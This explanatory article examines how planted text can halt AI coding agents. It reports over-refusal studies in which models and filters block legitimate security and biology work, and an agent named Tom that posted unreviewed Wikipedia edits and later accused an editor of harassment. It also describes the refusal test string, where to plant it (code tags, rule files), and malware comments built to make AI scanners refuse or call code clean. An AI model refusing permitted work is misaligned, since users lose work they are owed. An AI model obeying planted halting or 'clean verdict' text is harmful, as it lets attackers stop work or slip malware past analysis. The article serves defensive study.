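# Whether planted text can halt AI coding assistants, and how this differs from prompt injection

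## What happens when planted text halts a coding assistant?

A coding agent, or AI coding assistant, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in repeated steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, such as library developers, strangers who file bug reports and people who write web pages. Halting text is any text in that material that makes the agent refuse, pause or end its work. It may be there by accident, as when a harmless comment resembles something a safety system forbids, or somebody may have planted it. One documented case is a test string that Anthropic published to let developers trigger a refusal on purpose. It worked just as well when an outsider put it in a file, but Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude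 Magic String Denial of Service*.

Planting text to halt a coding assistant is a denial-of-service attack, which prevents a system from doing its work without necessarily taking control of it or stealing data. The more familiar danger is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction although neither its operator nor its user gave it. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security study of eight coding agents, calls the injection direct when the attacker's words go into the user's input or the system prompt, and indirect when they sit in a web page or document that the model later reads. The attacker in that study wanted control or data, and the researchers ran arbitrary commands through five of the agents and extracted files through four, without the user's approval. An attacker who only wants the work to stop needs much less than that, and may not need the model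 to follow any instruction.

### One failing test, call by call

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in that text. At each step, the harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: instructions, conversation history, file contents and the results of earlier commands. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user.

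*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's agent. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user, which ends the turn.

In a hypothetical invoicing program, a rounding test is failing, and somebody has planted a hostile comment in the file that contains the rounding function.

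1. The first call to the model contains the standing instructions and the developer's request. The model asks for a test run.
2. The harness runs the tests and appends the error output. The model asks for a search for the function that the error names.
3. The harness appends the search results. The model asks to read the file.
4. The harness reads the file and appends its contents, the hostile comment included.

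The comment is on the disk from the start, but it has no effect until the fourth call, when it becomes part of what the model receives from then on. It would have stayed harmless if the bug had been in another file. Planted text could also have reached the model sooner through command output or directory listings, which enter the context too. A test, for example, can print anything its author likes. Lee and colleagues found at least one route for outside text into every agent they examined.

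### Four places where the run can stop

Each reply from Anthropic's models includes a stop reason, a field that records why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including "tool_use", which means that the model has requested a command, and others that mark a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. Anthropic's sample loop for developers runs tools as long as the value is "tool_use" and returns the response in every other case. The loop therefore ends the same way whether the model finished a repair or refused it, and a developer who copies the sample without adding a check may not notice the difference.

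After reading the hostile comment, the model itself can treat the work as harmful and reply that it will not continue. Since the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes such replies as standard text responses, so the harness may handle the refusal as a normal ending.

A safety filter can also stop the work. This separate classifier checks the model's input or output and can end the response before the first word or partway through. The reply then carries the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The API returns it as a successful response (HTTP status code 200), so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* covers filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledges that they may block legitimate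 requests. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user gets a notice citing Anthropic's usage policy instead of code. One commenter recalls a developer whose game used words like "explode" and "destroy", which seemed to set off the block. Nobody in the thread tested this, but it suggests that ordinary material might trigger a filter.

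According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the model's own refusals and the filter's blocks both return the stop reason "refusal" on Fable 5, and the accompanying category identifies the classifier that acted. The stop reason alone therefore doesn't show which component ended a run.

The provider's server can also reject the request before the model produces anything. Anthropic returns an error in the 400 range when input fails its validation checks, which include a copyright check. Most of the other request errors that Anthropic documents for Claude Code concern size and form, such as a request body over 32 megabytes, and a planted sentence would not ordinarily cause one. A very long planted file might cause a related failure. When a single file refills the context straight after each automatic summary, Claude Code stops summarising after a few attempts and shows an error.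 Organisations on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also add their own policy check, and if it denies a request because of its content, Claude Code does not send the request again.

The last possibility is that every component works as designed and the agent obeys a written order to stop. The comment in the rounding file might contain a claim that automated tools must end their session when they reach it. If the model takes this as an instruction, it writes a closing message, which the harness treats as the end of the job. This is probably the hardest of the four cases to notice, because the reply can read like a considered decision. It is also the only one that is prompt injection in the strict sense, since a filter that reacts to a forbidden subject isn't following an instruction.

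### Why the stop can persist

Typing "please go on" will often fail to restart the assistant, because the hostile comment is still in the conversation history. Codex's requests are stateless, as Bolin explains. The server does not rely on a stored conversation, so the harness sends the whole history with every call, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The developer's message is added to the end of that history, and the same filter checks the hostile comment again.

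Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a refusal by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused it, or by clearing the history. Continuing without a reset brings further refusals. Frichette calls such a stop "sticky" and points out that an application that stores and replays its conversations can stay broken until an operator steps in.

A fault in older versions of Claude Code shows how one malformed but otherwise harmless item can make a whole conversation unusable, even with no attacker involved. A tool call with a name longer than 200 characters would enter the conversation history, and the server, which does not accept such names, rejected every later request that contained it. The command that condenses a long conversation did not help, because it sends the history to the model to be summarised, and the server rejected that request too. Reopening the saved conversation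 brought the bad name back. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.281 by shortening the name to fit the limit.

Automatic retries do little when planted text triggers a filter. Claude Code retries transient failures up to ten times, with growing pauses, which suits an overloaded server or a dropped connection. But sending the same request to the same filter usually produces the same refusal. If Anthropic's output filter cuts off a response early enough, Claude Code retries once and then reports the block.

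How hard the stop is to overcome depends on which component caused it. An explanation from the developer has no effect on a validation rule. If the model has declined or has followed a planted order, though, it may well be enough for the developer to write that the comment is not an instruction and that the work is legitimate. The structure of the agent matters too. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary. If the subagent opens the rounding file, the comment can stay out of the main conversation, provided the summary does not repeat it.

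### What "reliably" has to mean

The claim that some text reliably halts coding agents contains three conditions, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for all. The agent has to read the text. The text then has to trigger a stop. And nothing afterwards may restore the run, whether that is a retry, a second model or a person. The probability that a run halts and stays halted is the product

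P(read) × P(stop if read) × P(no recovery if stopped).

Each factor after the first is conditional on the event before it, so the product is exact and does not assume that the three are independent. Take some invented numbers. Half of all runs open the file, nine in ten of those stop, and four in ten of the stopped runs never recover:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18.

On these figures, a text that stops nine in ten of the agents that read it would end fewer than one run in five. Pasting the text straight into a prompt measures only the middle factor, how often agents stop once they have read it. Even that measurement needs a comparison with runs without the text, because agents sometimes stop for unrelated reasons and the text caused only the stops that would not otherwise have happened.

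Different people control the three factors. Whoever plants the text chooses where it goes, but which files the agent opens depends on the task. The second factor depends on the model and its filters, and can change overnight when a provider updates them. The last is mostly up to whoever runs the agent. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting under which the company's server passes a request that a filter has declined to another Claude model within the same call. Later turns of that conversation can then go straight to the second model for about an hour. The setting responds only to a filter's refusal, one category of refusal has no recommended substitute, and the original refusal stands if the second model has reached its rate limit. Still, if such a setting lowered the last factor in the invented example from 0.4 to 0.05, the product would fall to 0.0225, or about one run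 in forty-four, with the other two factors unchanged. The last factor would be high for a run in an automated build pipeline with no fallback and nobody watching who could rewind the conversation.

### One run, or every run on a repository

The figure of 0.18 describes a single run. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one halted for good would be about 86 per cent, and the chance that all ten did would be roughly four in a hundred million. But runs on one repository are far from independent, since they share the files, the model version and usually the settings. If one run on the rounding bug halts, a second attempt at the same bug probably will too, whereas a run that adds a new page to the manual may never open the file with the planted text.

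Clearing the conversation helps only the current session. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, but the comment is still on the disk, and the next session to open that file will read it again. To halt every run, the text has to be somewhere that every run reads, such as a rule file. Rule files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, hold a team's standing instructions for its agents, and Claude Code loads them in every session. Lee and colleagues confirmed that all eight of their agents took rule files from the project folder, where an attacker with access to the project could plant text, and that seven of the eight added the contents to the prompt without notifying the user. With the text in a rule file, P(read) rises to 1 and the product in the invented example doubles to 0.36. One agent in the study also kept its memory, a file that carries information from one session to the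 next, in the project folder, so an attacker could plant text there too, and starting a fresh session would not remove it.

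## How did a documented test string stop Claude, and does it still work?

From the Claude 4 models onward, when a safety filter cut off a response, the developer's program received a fragment, perhaps only a greeting, with the stop reason "refusal" and no message to explain it. The program had to detect this, tell the user something sensible and clean up the conversation, which is easy to get wrong and awkward to test. Without the refusal test string, a developer who wanted to see a refusal would have had to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules and hope that the filter caught it. Frichette explains that the string solved this problem because it produced a refusal every time and contained nothing harmful.

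In September 2025, Anthropic's public documentation included the string, with advice to send it as a prompt to test refusal handling. It begins with ANTHROPIC_MAGIC_STRING_TRIGGER_REFUSAL and ends with 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody types that by accident, so the string had practically no false positives, which made it useful both for testing and for stopping Claude on purpose.

The predictability also made the stop unusually persistent. A retry might succeed after a filter's borderline judgement about ambiguous code, but the test string caused a refusal at every turn until somebody removed it from the history. In a shared chat, one participant could use it to stop Claude from answering anyone. The sample code in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, the May 2026 version of the same documentation page, clears the whole conversation after a refusal, so a developer who copies it gets a working session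 but loses all the earlier context.

### Web pages and files

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as Aphyr, put the string on web pages and asked Claude to read them. Claude's chat often used an older copy of a page from a cache shared with other users, even when it indicated that it was downloading the page, so a newly planted string had no effect. Kingsbury got around this by asking for addresses that Claude had never fetched. In his tests, the string stopped Claude only inside a code element, the HTML tag that marks text as computer code. It did nothing in the page's headers or in an ordinary paragraph. One of his readers had already tried the string without the tag on his own sites and had seen no effect.

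Kingsbury does not say why the tag mattered. One possible explanation, which he did not test, is that Claude's browsing tool converted each page to Markdown, a plain-text format in which underscores can mark italics. Converters commonly put a backslash before every underscore in running text but leave code unchanged. The string has five underscores, so the added backslashes would prevent an exact match. Clawdbot, an agent program, seems to have prevented a match deliberately by replacing the underscores with spaces in prompts sent to Anthropic, according to an AI-written code walkthrough on Traces. If the Markdown explanation is right, a planted string can be visible on a page but not reach the filter in a form that matches.

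Kingsbury was getting a lot of spam written by language models, so he added the string to every page of his blog and expected the cached copies to expire within a few days. His screenshot shows a Claude chat paused after a question about one of his pages, with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the conversation. According to the notice, the filters stopped the chat, rather than a decision by the model. Kingsbury doesn't report whether the spam decreased. It may not have, since the string affected only Claude, and only when Claude read his pages.

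A reader, Tim McCormack, asked whether scattering the string through his repositories would make Claude refuse to work with them. Kingsbury thought it would, and suggested putting it in "one of those well-known .md files", presumably meaning rule files such as CLAUDE.md. The blogger cerement (2026) gave the same advice in February in *of agents and refusals*, but then had second thoughts because a CLAUDE.md file, whatever it contains, makes a project look as if its owner welcomes AI tools. People who dislike such tools may then think less of the code. The string would also block one company's models at most, because cerement knew of no equivalent for any other vendor.

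Anthropic's documentation may have been the first page to stop Claude in this way. Lizzie Moratti, a security researcher who posts as morattisec, wrote in January 2026 that Claude would apparently refuse if given a link to the page and asked what it was. She put a question mark after the claim, so it reads more like something she had heard than something she had tested.

Frichette's demonstration is the closest to a coding agent's normal work. He put the string in a file and had Claude read it, and Claude stopped immediately. He presents this as an example and doesn't give the number of runs or list the models. But Anthropic designed the string to work every time, so a single demonstration is stronger evidence than it would be for a hostile comment, which a model might or might not act on.

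The uses he has in mind go beyond vandalism. A customer on a shared system could plant the string in his own material so that an automated compliance check on it never finishes. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a similar case, in which an AI assessor reads a design document and then decides which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string, the assessor stops before any check begins, and the record of the run may look like a normal completion. The attacker wants to keep his own document from being examined, not to take the service down for others. Frichette adds that the string could also be used to test whether a chatbot runs on Claude, since one that suddenly refuses on receiving it almost certainly does.

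Frichette calls this an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, meaning that the fault lies with developers who pass untrusted text to the model and don't handle the refusal. This is fair for a company that builds its own product on Anthropic's API. It's less convincing when Anthropic built the product itself, as it did with the chat application that fetched the page and then stopped in Kingsbury's test, and with Claude Code, which Frichette lists among the affected products.

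Frichette's page also says that malware has used the technique, under the label "Vibe reversing", which presumably refers to analysts having an AI model reverse-engineer a suspicious program. This is plausible, and Moratti had suggested in January that a malicious program could carry the string to prevent analysis. But Frichette doesn't describe the sample or what happened when Claude read it, and the claim remains unverified. The closest support is a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, from someone who had seen many hacking-competition puzzles containing refusal strings. The comment is evidence that people plant such strings in programs, but its author thought that models ignored them.

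### The second string

Anthropic documented another string in the same style, beginning with ANTHROPIC_MAGIC_STRING_TRIGGER_REDACTED_THINKING, and some people who wanted to block Claude pasted in both. Some Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the safety systems flagged part of that reasoning, Anthropic sent it as an encrypted block to the developer's program, which had to return it unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* offered the second string as a way to produce such a block on demand. The string was not meant to stop the model, which could still use the encrypted reasoning and finish its answer.

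The second string was useful for testing, its real purpose. *agent*, a code change for the editor Zed, describes an intermittent failure with Claude's reasoning models that was hard to reproduce. The editor was mishandling the encrypted blocks, and putting the string in the prompt made the failure appear every time.

Frichette tried this string on several models and found that it did not reliably work as documented, probably because the feature had been removed. According to a GitHub issue, Claude 3.7 had encrypted reasoning blocks, but Anthropic removed them in the Claude 4 models. A comment in the test code of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, is consistent with this. Supermodel Tools' *test_redacted_thinking* shows that the developers could not get an encrypted block out of Sonnet 4.5 with the string, wondered whether the string was broken, and kept the test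 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, resells Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* still included the string in March 2026, well after the newer models had stopped responding to it.

### Tom and the Wikipedia talk page

The fullest account of someone using the refusal string against a working agent comes from Wikipedia. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Tom, an agent built on Claude, ran the account on a schedule and published edits without a person checking them first. It wrote articles rather than code, but it worked in the same loop as a coding agent. Volunteers recognised the articles as AI-written and flagged them on 6 March, and Tom then disclosed that it was an AI agent. An editor responded by posting the string on the account's talk page, where Wikipedians discuss a user's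 work.

Tom (clawtom) wrote in a 9 March blog post, *The Refusal String Attack*, that the session ended every time a scheduled run fetched the talk page. This is close to the worst case for the three probabilities in the previous section, because the schedule took the agent to the poisoned page, the string stopped it there, and no one was present to restart it.

Finding the cause took twelve hours. The runs left no error message, so a refusal looked the same from outside as a timeout, a rate limit or a bug in the operator's code. The logs showed a series of usage-policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden, when the cause was something it was reading. The operator's side therefore took away the agent's Wikipedia task, but the runs kept failing. The post doesn't explicitly say why, but it mentions that earlier runs had left the string in the runner's saved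 context, which would explain the continued failures. The operator fixed the problem by changing the program to replace the string before it reached the model and by clearing the saved context.

All of this is the agent's own account, and a language model can write a fluent account of debugging that never happened. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, supports the outline that an editor posted the string and the agent fell silent. This is weak evidence that the string caused the silence, because another editor also blocked the account, and the silence continued for days after the agent's blog had described the repair. Something other than the string must have kept it quiet for part of that time. No other source confirms the dead runs, the log entries or the twelve hours. Malwarebytes and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* also mention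 the kill switch, but both draw on the agent's blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* confirms the ban.

The accounts also differ on details. Tom's blog gives NanoClaw as the software the agent ran on, while The Wikipedian gives OpenClaw. A proposed code change by clawtom (2026), *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, attributes the refusal string to NanoClaw, although it was Anthropic's. The outage is still credible, though the twelve-hour figure is less certain. The outage fits what Frichette and Kingsbury saw, and an API that returned refusals without an explanation would be expected to cause a silent failure.

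The later events are better documented. Less than a week after blocking the agent, the administrator asked on the talk page what it had been for, and it answered at length. An editor posted the string again. This time the agent kept running and wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment. The editor then searched the operator's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

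In a later post, *The Interrogation*, clawtom (2026) describes the string as a prompt injection technique that has no effect on its responses. By then the string probably had no effect on the program as a whole, but the post doesn't mention that it had shut the agent down a few days earlier. The earlier post was also more accurate in saying that the attack needed no injection, since the string gave the model no instruction to follow.

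The operator's separate replacement step in the main session is more likely to have protected the agent than the filter for fetched web pages in the proposed code change. According to the change's description, the filter caught the string. But a reviewer found that the filter as submitted had no effect, because it returned the cleaned text under field names that the surrounding software ignored. The original page, including the string, would still have gone to the model.

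### The comparison with EICAR

Tom's blog compares the string to the EICAR test file, and so does a reader in Tildes' *Blocking Claude*, a forum discussion of Kingsbury's post. EICAR is a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design, so people can test a scanner without using real malware. A Hacker News commenter compared the string to GTUBE, a piece of text that serves the same purpose for spam filters. All three are fixed, harmless pieces of text that trigger a documented response.

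As the agent's post notes, people run EICAR on their own computers, whereas a stranger put the refusal string on the talk page. That difference is only in how the two were used, since somebody could also leave an EICAR file on another person's machine. The consequences differ more. A scanner that finds EICAR normally blocks or isolates that file and goes on to the next, whereas Claude lost the whole session, including unrelated work, and refused again at every later turn. EICAR would be comparable if it made the scanner shut down, and shut down again at each restart because the file's contents were still in its log.

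EICAR also differs in that it checks whether a scanner detects anything. Developers who sent the refusal string already knew that Anthropic's side would respond, and wanted to see what their own programs would do next. A successful test therefore didn't show how well the filter recognised dangerous material.

### Whether it still works

The string probably no longer works, at least on recent models. Frichette writes at the top of his page that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026 and that readers should consider the technique deprecated. He doesn't say which models he retested.

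Anthropic appears to have made no announcement, but a change to its documentation is consistent with the string no longer working. By 13 May 2026, the string was gone from *Streaming refusals*, although the advice to reset the conversation remained. Anthropic gave no reason there for the removal. That alone would prove little, because deleting a string from a manual doesn't disable it, and hundreds of people had copies by then.

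In a comment posted to the Hacker News thread by 2 May, a user who had independently tried the string on Opus 4.7 reported that the model continued the conversation and could even repeat the string back, so it must have received it. Tom's second encounter with the string also ended without a refusal, but the operator's program had probably removed the string before it reached the model, so that result isn't evidence of how Anthropic handles it. The Hacker News test covers only one user and one model, and Sonnet 4.5, the model in Kingsbury's screenshot, might in principle have gone on reacting to the string for longer.

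If the user on Hacker News typed the string straight into the conversation, as seems likely, Anthropic disabled it entirely for that model. The reader on Tildes had suggested a narrower patch, in which Anthropic would ignore the string in tool results, such as fetched pages and files, but keep it working in prompts that developers send themselves. One of Kingsbury's commenters predicted something similar. That patch would have let developers keep using the string for testing and protected agents from most planted copies, though perhaps not from a copy in a rule file, which can enter the context without a tool call.

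As a result, developers lost a convenient test, and the current version of Anthropic's page offers no substitute. Refusals are easier to diagnose, though, because the reply now includes a short explanation as well as a category. Someone in the position of Tom's operator would see more than a stopped run and a policy violation. Developers can still miss a refusal when they submit requests in a batch, because the system lists the refused request as succeeded and only the stop reason shows that it was refused.

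The string no longer stops Claude, but old descriptions of it can still be found. Olejnik's undated article still presented it in August 2026 as a dependable way to stop Claude. Kingsbury's post is also undated and contains no correction. Cerement's advice was sound when it appeared in February but is now out of date. A reader who finds any of these first could easily conclude that the attack still works.

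Copies of the string also remain in repositories, though some owners had doubts about them from the start. One Hacker News user who had put the string in a project's Claude file said they had no idea whether it was useful. *A project to reject AI agents via AGENTS.md*, also known as no-agents.md, offers developers who don't want AI agents in their code a CLAUDE.md file "to repel" Claude, but the people behind it concede that the approach isn't airtight. In June 2026, after the reported patch, DokuWiki's code search still listed a repository with this file, which wraps the string in a mock development process that asks the agent to do nothing for several centuries. With the string disabled, Claude stops only if it follows the written request.

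## Can text about dangerous subjects make a safety filter stop the work?

With the refusal test string disabled, anyone who wants to trigger a safety filter has to plant text that resembles what the filter exists to catch. The big providers keep their filters private, but LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a public one. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, reads a text alongside a written policy and returns a score for how badly the text violates that policy. Whoever runs it picks a cutoff. With s for the score and t for the cutoff, the request goes through only if

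s(everything the filter reads) < t.

If the filter reads a coding agent's whole context, it scores the contents of files as well as the developer's request. A developer may only want a rounding function fixed, and the model may recognize that a comment about nerve gas is irrelevant to the task. The filter still stops the work if the score passes the cutoff, because the score doesn't take into account the model's judgment or who wrote each sentence. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous text but also stops more harmless work. Commercial providers may combine several safeguards, and LatchBio points out that outsiders can see that something was blocked but not which safeguard blocked it.

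### The Hades packages

In June 2026, somebody put text of this kind into Hades, a variant of the Shai-Hulud malware. Shai-Hulud spreads through npm and PyPI, the public registries from which JavaScript and Python developers install packages. Hades hid in Python packages for bioinformatics and AI work, and stole access tokens, keys and other credentials from the machines that ran them. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report by Socket, a company that checks packages for malware, adds 23 malicious package versions to 37 package files that Socket had found the weekend before.

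The main malicious file begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and, according to SC Media, a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. JavaScript skips comments, so this one has no effect when the program runs, and the scrambled malware starts right after it. Socket infers that the attackers wrote the comment for AI scanners and for the assistants that human analysts use, apparently so that a model would refuse before it got to the malware. In a badly built scanner, according to Socket, the comment might cause a refusal, confuse the model, or lead it to a verdict too early.

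StepSecurity (2026), another security company, instead reads the opening comment as an instruction for a model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a reassuring report. That would be ordinary prompt injection, since the attacker wants a particular answer. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) follows StepSecurity's reading and lists a safety refusal separately, as another way a scanner could fail. Zscaler labels the false clean verdict "observed", but the label refers to the instruction in the file, and Zscaler describes no scanner that obeyed it.

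The two accounts may concern different versions of the file, because Zscaler gives fingerprints for two variants. For the version that SC Media describes, Socket's explanation is more convincing, because asking for help with nuclear weapons is unlikely to get a file judged safe. But that explanation rests on Socket's own analysis. SC Media took it from Socket, and the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), reprinted Socket's passage without adding a test.

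Socket also cautions that the comment is "not a magical bypass against static detection". It doesn't affect tools that match known patterns, measure how random a file's contents look, parse the structure of its code or monitor what a package does when it runs, because these tools don't refuse anything. Since Hades, Socket has reported another npm package that combines safety-triggering comments with prompt injection and large amounts of filler text.

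### The comment or the malware?

Anyone with the file can check that it contains the comment, but the evidence for the comment's effect is weak. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one user on X asked Claude Fable to scan the file and got the message "Chat paused". The reporter, Bruno Ferreira, calls this "by no means scientific" and expects companies to configure dedicated scanning models better.

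*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports a broader test by the security company JFrog on a related file, a Shai-Hulud sample from npm. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons, which may differ from the text in the Hades packages. Cohen gave the file to several models through chat windows and APIs, inside Claude Code and on a local machine. Every Claude setup, including Claude Code, blocked it. Gemini's API also blocked it, but Gemini's chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the scrambled code.

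In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before a refusal replaced the unfinished answer. This is consistent with a filter that acts separately from the model. Cohen adds that such a filter evaluates the entire input at once, so the planted text would have worked as well at the end of the file. But putting it first helps against an agent that reads a file in pieces, because the agent stops before it sees any of the real code.

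Cohen doesn't give the number of runs, so these yes-or-no results for a single file can't show a refusal rate. A more serious problem is that the file contained real malware, and Anthropic's filters cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. Cohen attributes the blocks to the planted text but doesn't mention a run without it. The filter might have cut off the answer because the answer was becoming a detailed analysis of malware. The same doubt applies to the paused chat with Fable.

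In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) added inert text to a harmless JavaScript simulation of a network whose parts attract and repel each other, then had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the code in Claude Code. The text included legal threats, wrong comments and strings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In all seven tests, the model identified the inert text as dead code or prompt injection and carried on. Each condition was run only once, but nothing in the results suggests that weapons text alone was enough to stop this model.

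However, when the file contained readable malware, with functions that built ransom notes and lists of exploits, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs. Opus fully decoded one scrambled sample, but it refused to read further in a partly scrambled file with realistic malware. The refusal counts come from a search for phrases such as "malware" and "do not run", which could also match a helpful warning. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten runs by hand, though, and agreed with the search each time.

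Weapons text in harmless code therefore had no effect on Opus 4.6, while weapons text on top of malware stopped every Claude setup that Cohen tried. The malware could have caused the blocks, but the results could also mean that the newer filters are stricter about weapons, or that a long passage works where short strings don't. Separating these explanations would require testing one model on the Hades file with and without the comment, and on a harmless file with the same comment, enough times to estimate how often each is blocked. Socket, Cohen and Tom's Hardware report no such experiment.

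For a coding agent, P(read) also depends heavily on the task. An agent fixing a rounding bug has little reason to open a file deep inside an installed package, so P(read) is low in ordinary work. It is close to 1 when the developer asks whether the package is safe, which is presumably the situation the attackers had in mind. The main danger then is that a program treats "no answer" as "nothing found" and lets the package through. Cohen and Zscaler both advise developers to treat a refusal as a missing verdict and send the file to other checks.

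### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Harmless requests can also resemble forbidden ones by accident, as in security work, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Each consisted of one prompt and one reply, and all the work was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

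Prompts with security-sensitive words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" met a refusal in 30.5% of cases, against 11.2% for prompts without them. The ratio is 2.72, which makes the words look like the main cause. They can't account for most of the refusals, however. If x is the share of prompts that contained such words, then

0.305x + 0.112(1 − x) = 0.122,

which gives x ≈ 0.05, or roughly 120 prompts. Those prompts produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so came from prompts without any of the listed words.

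Campbell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and measured how often each classifier scored a refused prompt higher than an accepted one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier using only the presence of the sensitive words or a claim of authorisation reached 0.572, while one using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, reached 0.827. Refusals therefore seem to depend on how closely a whole request resembles a harmful one. Planted text that relied on a list of alarming words would probably trigger fewer refusals than a passage that reads like a forbidden request.

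A weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of prompts contain different requests, rather than the same requests reworded. Campbell and colleagues call the groups semantically equivalent, but the arithmetic above shows that together they make up the entire dataset. Students who wrote "exploit" may have asked for riskier things. The models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis prompts and none of the prompts about reading logs.

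The finding on authorisation rests on a better comparison. Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they were defenders or that the exercise was official, against 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote these prompts without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7% on the same tasks. A team that writes "this is authorised security work" in its rule file might make refusals more likely, at least with models like these.

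It is harder to say whether any of this applies to text in a repository. The students typed the sensitive words themselves, so a model had some reason to connect the words with what the user wanted. In a repository, the words are in a file while the user is asking for something else, and a model that distinguishes the file's text from the user's request has less reason to refuse. The models also date from 2024. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, but an agent that responded this way might do poor work without ending the run. They argue that refusals would do more damage to autonomous agents, which can't rephrase a request as a person can, but they did not test any. Their results show that a resemblance to harmful requests can stop legitimate work, but don't give a value for P(stop if read).

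### Routine biology work

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 61 routine biology research tasks, using 16 combinations of model and harness. Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. All of these models, along with Grok and Gemini, also ran in a harness called PI. The researchers adapted each task from published work. In one, the agent had to propose peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. Most tasks came with data files that the agent could open during the run, and each combination attempted every task three times.

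The refusal rate on these tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and the Opus models refused the most. In most combinations the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that every refusal was a mistake. The tasks are legitimate research, but some of the knowledge could also help someone cause harm, and a cautious provider might accept losing some legitimate work.

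The filters also missed many hidden hazards. The benchmark has a second set of 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only an analysis of the sequence in the file reveals that it is a toxin. Refusal rates on this set ranged from 1% to 62%, and nearly every combination refused these tasks less often than the routine ones. Combinations that refused many tasks in one set also refused many in the other (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to surface wording.

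Like a planted file, the concealed tasks pair an innocent request with a dangerous attachment. But their hazards take analysis to find, while halting text has to be as conspicuous as possible. The routine tasks have conspicuous wording, but much of it is in the request itself. Neither set pairs an innocent request with a conspicuously worded file, as a proper test of planted text would.

LatchBio took 73 problems from the benchmark, 40 of them routine, and copied the data files into the text. It then ran six openly available safety classifiers on the result, with no agent or model behind them. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 22 of the 40 routine tasks, and three others flagged between 11 and 14 each. The most frequently flagged tasks named a disease or a well-known hazard, such as malaria or Salmonella. The reasons were often absurd. Llama Guard classed an Ebola diagnostic test as abuse of a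 code interpreter, and another classifier labelled a malaria project as sexual content.

One small classifier, WildGuard, sometimes repeated itself instead of giving a verdict on long genetic sequences. Developers decide how a tool handles unusable filter output, and some tools would probably stop the request to be safe. The filters tested aren't the ones in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini. The test shows that a filter can misjudge a harmless mixture of request and file, but it doesn't measure what the file contributed, because the requests named the same diseases.

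A small risk also grows over a long run because, as Wintermute and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If each call to the model had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in a run of 50 calls would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Real calls aren't independent, though, and a run that gets past the filter once will probably keep doing so until it opens a new file.

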